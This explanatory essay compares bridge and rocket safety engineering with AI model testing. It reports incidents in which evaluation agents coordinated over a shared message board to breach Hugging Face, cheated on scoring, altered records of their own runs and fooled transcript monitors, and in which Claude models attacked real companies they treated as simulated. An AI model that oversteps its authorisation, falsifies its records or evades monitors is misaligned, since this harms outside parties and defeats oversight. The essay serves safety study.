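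OpenAI had assumed that each sandbox isolated its agent from the internet and from the other agents. But according to its technical report on the incident, many sandboxes relied on the same internal service for installing software. Agents could leave messages for each other on that service, which also had some access to the internet. The service was a shared dependency, like the power supply in the cooling-water example.

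The message board also let agents learn from each other's discoveries. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents, and each has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out. About two of them will find it working alone, but if they post it on the board, every agent that reads the board can use it. Testing agents in isolation would therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

Agents also took on each other's goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that recognised in its reasoning that an action against Hugging Face would be unauthorised. It paused until another agent posted "GO" on the board, treated that as authorisation, and continued. A few agents refused to join the attack, but at its height more than 90% of those active on the board took part.

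Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (about 22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but expected the scoring program to check how they had found them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

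OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
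| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded the software service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these missed signs, which resemble the O-ring damage before the Challenger accident. But NASA's managers had argued about the O-rings for years, while some of OpenAI's leaders did not know the message board existed.

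OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations.

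The agents' efforts to deceive the scoring program have no counterpart among the engineering mechanisms. A faulty gauge misled Hubble's engineers, whereas some agents developed ways to make the record of their own test show a different action from the one they had taken. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied. All the alterations they saw were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse most of the material.

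### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents. In August the company found a fourth that it had missed in its first search. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

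All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

| Claude model | What it did | How it ended |
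|---|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it accidentally made its target unreachable | It used up its budget, having tried eight times to abandon the task |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied users' data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and reached a security company's database | The website that hosted the software removed it after about an hour |
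| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour this severe. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that an incident in April had gone undetected for about three months. The incident with Opus 4.6 happened in January, so it had gone undetected for about seven months.

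In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that the research model had stopped on its own. But when staff later restarted the model many times from that point, it stopped in only about 5% of runs. Anthropic had relied on a single lucky run, which, like a handful of successful Shuttle flights, could not show how often things would go well.

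After a longer investigation, Anthropic blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supports this revised explanation. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so a connection nobody knew about cannot explain the unauthorised actions the model took.

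The false statement about the internet resembles the mistaken specification behind the loss of Ariane 5, because everyone who relied on either one misunderstood the system. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had never tested an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. A combinatorial test could have paired these two conditions, but only if someone had listed them both.

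One safeguard had a common-cause weakness. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads transcripts after a run would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true. When staff removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

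Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and that every task has a solution. Testers must also tell the model which actions are forbidden, rather than which are supposedly impossible. Anthropic's own pre-release tests now include simulations of the incidents.

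### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the results are then a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%

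of their trials, a tenth of the true rate. More trials of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Researchers can easily look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but models do not write down everything that affects their answers. Researchers can also ask the model whether it is in a test. This shows whether the model can tell, but not whether it would have considered the question unprompted. AISI's 2026 results show this difference in tests of whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. Without prompting, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than the earlier Sonnet 4.5 did. When AISI asked them, both could distinguish tests from real use.

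Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes what the model does. To find out, researchers have to alter that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did this in 2025. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers edited the reasoning to remove this recognition, covert actions became more common, and when they strengthened it, covert actions became rarer. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

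Anthropic used a similar method on its incidents. Staff restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence in front of it and counted what it did over many runs. For Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the similar name, the results were:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted on the real system | Runs in which it scanned the system, changed data or tried to get past a login |
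|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made little difference, because the model's reasoning already described it as real. The model had assumed it had permission, and it mostly stopped when the evidence contradicted that assumption.

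Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but clearer signs that the systems were real did not change its actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to think they came from real systems. Mythos 5's stated belief may therefore have been partly an excuse for continuing. Asking the model did not settle this, because it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

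Recognising a test made the model behave better in the OpenAI and Apollo experiments, but in Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, models behaved worse when they believed the situation was fake. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 described the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning, and the newer models also did harm only after calling the environment simulated. Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use.

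The simulations cannot show how these models would treat real systems, because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct. Anthropic's automated tester also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. The harmful runs should still be taken seriously, because in the original incidents Mythos 5 and the research model called real systems simulated and attacked them.

Bridges and rockets have nothing equivalent to evaluation awareness. Steel at a given temperature bends by the same amount under a given load, whether the load comes from a test rig or from traffic, so engineers who reproduce the relevant physical conditions also reproduce the behaviour. AI testers have to reproduce the conditions as the model interprets them, and the model may detect clues that they missed. Anthropic suspects that some of its simulations were recognisable as tests because a language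 model had written the messages supposedly from people, and they read that way.

The closest engineering parallel to an AI model that recognises tests is Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company admitted in 2015 that the cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. People wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developers may have no line of code to remove. They can still compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use, or try to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, as deployment simulation does by replaying earlier conversations.

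## Engineering practices applied to AI testing

Some lessons from bridges and rockets apply to AI models almost unchanged because they are about evidence from tests. A test that leaves out the conditions of real use can mislead reviewers about a language model as easily as about an aircraft cabin, and the math for rare failures is the same for both. Lessons that depend on physics, or on a design that stays the same for years, apply less well.

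### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

After the Tacoma Narrows collapse, engineers could describe in equations the force that the design had left out, and calculate how stiff the next deck had to be. AI developers have no validated theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its design and training, so they have to observe how it behaves. If a model behaves well in two situations, they cannot assume it will behave well in a third that seems to lie between them.

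AI models also change too quickly to build up a long track record. The makers of the Delta rocket could draw on several years of Thor launches, but OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. According to a Japanese summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, OpenAI has warned that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for a more capable one.

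AI models are much easier to test in bulk than aircraft. De Havilland had to use up a whole cabin in a fatigue test, but an AI company can test a million identical copies of a model without wearing any of them out. It can also restart a copy from the same point many times, as Anthropic did when it investigated its incidents. But identical copies share every fault, as the two navigation units on Ariane 5 did, so millions of users can run into the same problem on the same day.

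Developers can also withdraw a model quickly if it runs on their own computers. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. But if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model), it cannot recall the copies that other people keep and share. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as breaking into another company's systems.

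### Deployment simulation

Deployment simulation takes advantage of cheap copies and of the large record that users leave behind. OpenAI described the method in June 2026, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying information.
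2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
5. A grading model counts how often each listed kind occurs, and the researchers use that rate as their forecast.
6. After the release, they repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

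The last step resembles NASA's post-launch assessment review.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying to users about tool use. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

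They compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

| What the researchers compared | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall, in 13 cases where its rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Right in 12 | Challenging prompts: right in 7 |
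| Forecasting GPT-5.4's rates for nine kinds of forbidden content | Closer for 6 | Challenging prompts: closer for 3 |
| Forecasting GPT-5.4's rates for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Closer for 11 | Assuming no change: closer for 9 |

The challenging prompts predicted the direction of change about as well as a coin toss. The simulation did much better, getting 12 of 13 right, though with so few cases that result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 64%.

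The evidence on exact rates is weaker. On the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. OpenAI emphasises the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for eight of them. But selecting these 11 favours the simulation, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least that factor for each of them. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change this much.

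OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

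To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The simulated and real rates should have matched, so any difference had to come from how the simulation ran the model and its tools. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed one likely cause, a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that serves users. The next set of forecasts will test that fix better than this analysis does.

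Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during those releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about that behaviour when they ran the audit. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

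The simulation had a clearer advantage in avoiding evaluation awareness. The researchers showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests. Real users sometimes quiz a model or give it their homework, which seems to explain many of the real conversations it mislabelled.

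Simulating an agent is harder because it uses tools that can change files or contact other computers. An unreleased model with access to real tools could cause the harm that the researchers are trying to predict. They therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with coding agents. A third model then had to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one simulated record. At first, it picked the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code, examples of earlier responses and read-only access to some services. After that, the third model picked the simulated record 49.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

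The original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. An agent that does something unprecedented may therefore be the hardest to simulate. Simulating agents one at a time would also miss the kind of cooperation seen in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages, behaviour just below that limit would occur

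1,000,000,000 / 200,000 = 5,000 times.

A billion messages is about two from each of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2025. Five thousand rude answers among them might be tolerable, but not 5,000 sets of usable instructions for a weapon. The limit of 5,000 per billion also applies to each kind of misbehaviour separately, so ten kinds just below it could together occur nearly 50,000 times.

Simulating more conversations is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 90% chance of missing it, even though it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the oversampling.

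Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1 in 1,000 of the total, and does so in 1 in 10,000 of those. A random million conversations would include about 1,000 on chemistry and would probably show no failure. If the researchers instead simulated 100,000 chemistry conversations, they would expect to see about ten failures. They could then estimate the overall rate as

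(10 / 100,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 in 10 million.

With only ten failures observed, the estimate could be off by about a factor of two in either direction. But this method works only if the researchers already suspect chemistry. Extra chemistry conversations will not reveal a failure that occurs in conversations about gardening.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when that chance was too small for such an answer to appear in an ordinary test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular one without waiting for it to appear. They then measured how the highest chance among the prompts rose as they added more prompts.

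As a simplified example, suppose the highest chance of a harmful answer from any single prompt is 1 in 10 million among 100 prompts, 1 in a million among 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. If this trend continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will produce a harmful answer 1 time in 100. Jones and colleagues fitted a more careful curve, based on the statistics of extreme values, and forecast behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

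Most of the method's forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the measured value. If it estimates a rate of 1 in 100, the true rate could therefore easily be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. That is precise enough to warn a developer about a problem but too rough to show that a model meets a strict limit. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. A new tool or a new group of users could break the trend, much as a colder launch exposed the Shuttle's O-rings to temperatures outside the range of earlier flights.

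### Staged release

Staged release resembles commissioning because each stage exposes the model to more of its intended use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process into research in sandboxes, internal use with close monitoring, and external release.

Suppose a new model misbehaves once in a million messages, and a company's users send a billion messages a day. If the company releases the model to 1% of its users, they will encounter about ten cases on the first day, compared with about 1,000 in a full release. Ten cases are enough to reveal the problem if someone is looking for it, and the limited release affects a hundredth as many people.

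At the Large Hadron Collider, engineers raised the current in steps, knowing that each step put more stress on every joint. An AI company can increase several things separately, including the number of users, the length of tasks and the number of tools the model can use. Adding more users who have short chats with the model provides almost no evidence about how it will behave during a ten-hour task. A developer that publishes a model's weights also cannot control the later stages of deployment, because other people decide how to use their copies.

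OpenAI says its staff look for signs of misbehaviour during training, monitor internal use and review what agents do over a whole task. Head Topics reports that the company uses these signs to decide whether to continue, change or interrupt training. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to the monitoring system's notifications too and switched off a security alert.

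OpenAI has also acted on such signals. It paused access to its long-horizon model after seeing unwanted actions, and it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In August 2026 it slowed some training of its most advanced models. thezvi quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saying that the largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. OpenAI started the largest run on August 28.

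With GPT-4o and the long-horizon model, OpenAI decided to stop after seeing the behaviour. Engineers often set a limit for stopping beforehand, because it is then harder to argue away. CERN, for example, programmed its magnets to shut down at a fixed voltage. Deployment simulation could provide similar limits for AI. It forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, so OpenAI could have decided to stop and investigate if it found eight or more in the first 100,000. If the forecast were correct, that many would appear by chance in only about one in 2,600 releases. At the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, OpenAI would almost certainly have found eight or more. The limit would have to be somewhat higher to allow for the forecast's usual error.

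### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In an invented example, a company wants to let its staff use an AI agent to write code:

| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Staff can use the agent on the company's code at an acceptable risk |
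| Supporting claims | The agent cannot reach outside systems; a monitor would notice harmful actions; staff could stop the agent in time |
| Evidence | Attempts to break out of the sandbox; the monitor's results on planted incidents; timed shutdown drills |
| Argument | Why this evidence supports each claim, such as why the testers were at least as capable of breaking out as the agent |

If the three supporting claims are independent and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they can be only about 86% confident that all three are true. Writing the claims down also makes shared weaknesses easier to spot. For example, OpenAI's evaluation sandboxes relied on a common software service, so a reviewer of such a case could have asked whether agents could use it to reach each other.

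In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize some safety cases for AI for leaving out the argument. They cite a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. If a developer showed that a model failed 50 hacking tasks, for instance, the developer would still have to explain why the model would also fail at real attacks, and whether it was trying to succeed at the tasks.

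Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI safety cases begin too late. In other industries, engineers start the safety case early in development and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where engineers can argue that an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument.

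An AI developer that started earlier might remove dangerous material from the training data, or consider whether a more capable design would make a model's reasoning harder to read. Some earlier work proposed a separate safety case for the first phase of training, but Feakins and colleagues object that dividing the process this way hides how one stage affects the next.

AI developers cannot yet do everything the aerospace comparison would require. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to an impact, but nobody can calculate how removing some training data will change a model's behaviour in general. An early AI safety case would therefore contain more plans than evidence, and much of its argument would still have to depend on tests of the finished model. The timing criticism is stronger. A safety case written only for public release would have come too late for the attack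 on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, and for the problems that OpenAI's long-horizon model caused during internal use.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a model's training could continue. This would address part of the criticism, but only if a weak case could stop the training.

A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start. Either could be right about a particular company, depending on whether its staff look for evidence against the safety claim. The engineers who reviewed Ariane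 5 had plenty of documents, but they did not examine the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outsiders are better placed to look for evidence against a company's claims, but only if they can see enough of its work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine how the most advanced AI companies manage safety and security, including their internal use of AI and their decision-making. An auditor who tested only the finished model could miss problems that arise from interactions among the model, the computers it runs on and the staff.

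They describe four assurance levels and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

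Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. The deployment-simulation study supports this concern. It found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation.

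METR and Redwood Research tried deeper access in 2026, when each placed a researcher inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to review the monitoring of its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and used computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. The company said it had fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

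OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers therefore had to trust OpenAI's choice of what was sensitive.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to further assessments by four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR agreed to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire agreed to study the inner workings of models during training.

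These terms are less generous than those OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that the assessments are short, that OpenAI limits whom the evaluators may talk to, and that none of the assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers made similar criticisms.

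Apollo did win the right to explain publicly the limits of its work, including how any removed information affects its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Outside readers will at least be able to tell where the assessment is incomplete, unlike readers of Thiokol's one-page O-ring summary.

Outsiders without such access can run a weaker form of deployment simulation with public data such as WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation still identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a model is fit for release.

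### What developers say their tests still miss

On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published a paper on the limits of safety tests. According to Business Standard, the paper criticised tests that use a single prompt and count how often a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, but it would fail a person who needed sympathy and information about where to get help. A model can also refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after several harmless-looking questions. In Anthropic's example, a user prepares a romance scam by pretending to help a widowed relative find a partner.

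If a model has a 2% chance of giving a bad reply at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in 20 turns is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

A single-prompt test would show only the 2%. Anthropic recommends having another AI play the user and respond to what the model says, then failing the model if any of its replies is unacceptable.

Deployment simulation tests only one reply at a time, usually following the earlier part of a real conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. They were estimating how often ordinary users meet known problems, while Anthropic was also concerned with people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so the finding doesn't contradict Anthropic. The user's earlier messages in a simulated conversation were replies to the old model, so the simulation can't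 measure how a determined user would adapt to the new one.

Anthropic also warned about using AI models to grade the answers. A grader may score longer answers higher, or pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning. Deployment simulation has the same weakness because it relies on a grading model before and after release. If the grader fails to detect a kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the count after release can agree even though both are wrong.

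OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explained the limits of three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. Fixed tests cover known risks in selected settings. They are good for comparing one model with the next, but a model can pass them and still misbehave in a situation they don't cover. The audits found models using other people's credentials and inventing data without telling the user. But OpenAI acknowledged that the results depend on the auditors' methods and resources, and do not show how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

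### A margin for unlisted risks

The NASA-funded study recommended multiplying the calculated risk of a complex new space system by about five in difficult conditions. Williams and colleagues publish their forecasts and the errors in them, but add no such margin. A developer could still be applying one privately.

OpenAI's errors show how expensive a cautious margin would be. Suppose a company will tolerate a certain kind of misbehaviour in at most 10 of every 100,000 replies. To allow for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, it would need a forecast below

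10 / 21 ≈ 0.5 per 100,000, or about 1 in 200,000.

That is also the lowest rate OpenAI expects its simulations to measure. A company that wanted this much margin would first need a more accurate or much larger simulation.

This margin would cover only underappreciated risks. For unknown risks, the developer could start from the audit. If a perfect audit finds no new misbehaviour in 100,000 randomly chosen replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of any one unseen kind. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new misbehaviour above this same rate. At that rate, a billion replies could include up to 30,000 cases of each unseen kind.

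Neither calculation accounts for how serious a case would be. CERN's engineers prepared for a serious failure by fitting relief ports for the largest helium leak they could conceive, whatever its cause. An AI company could likewise assume that an agent will escape its sandbox and limit the passwords, money and outside systems it could then reach. These limits would reduce the damage even from a failure that no test had revealed.
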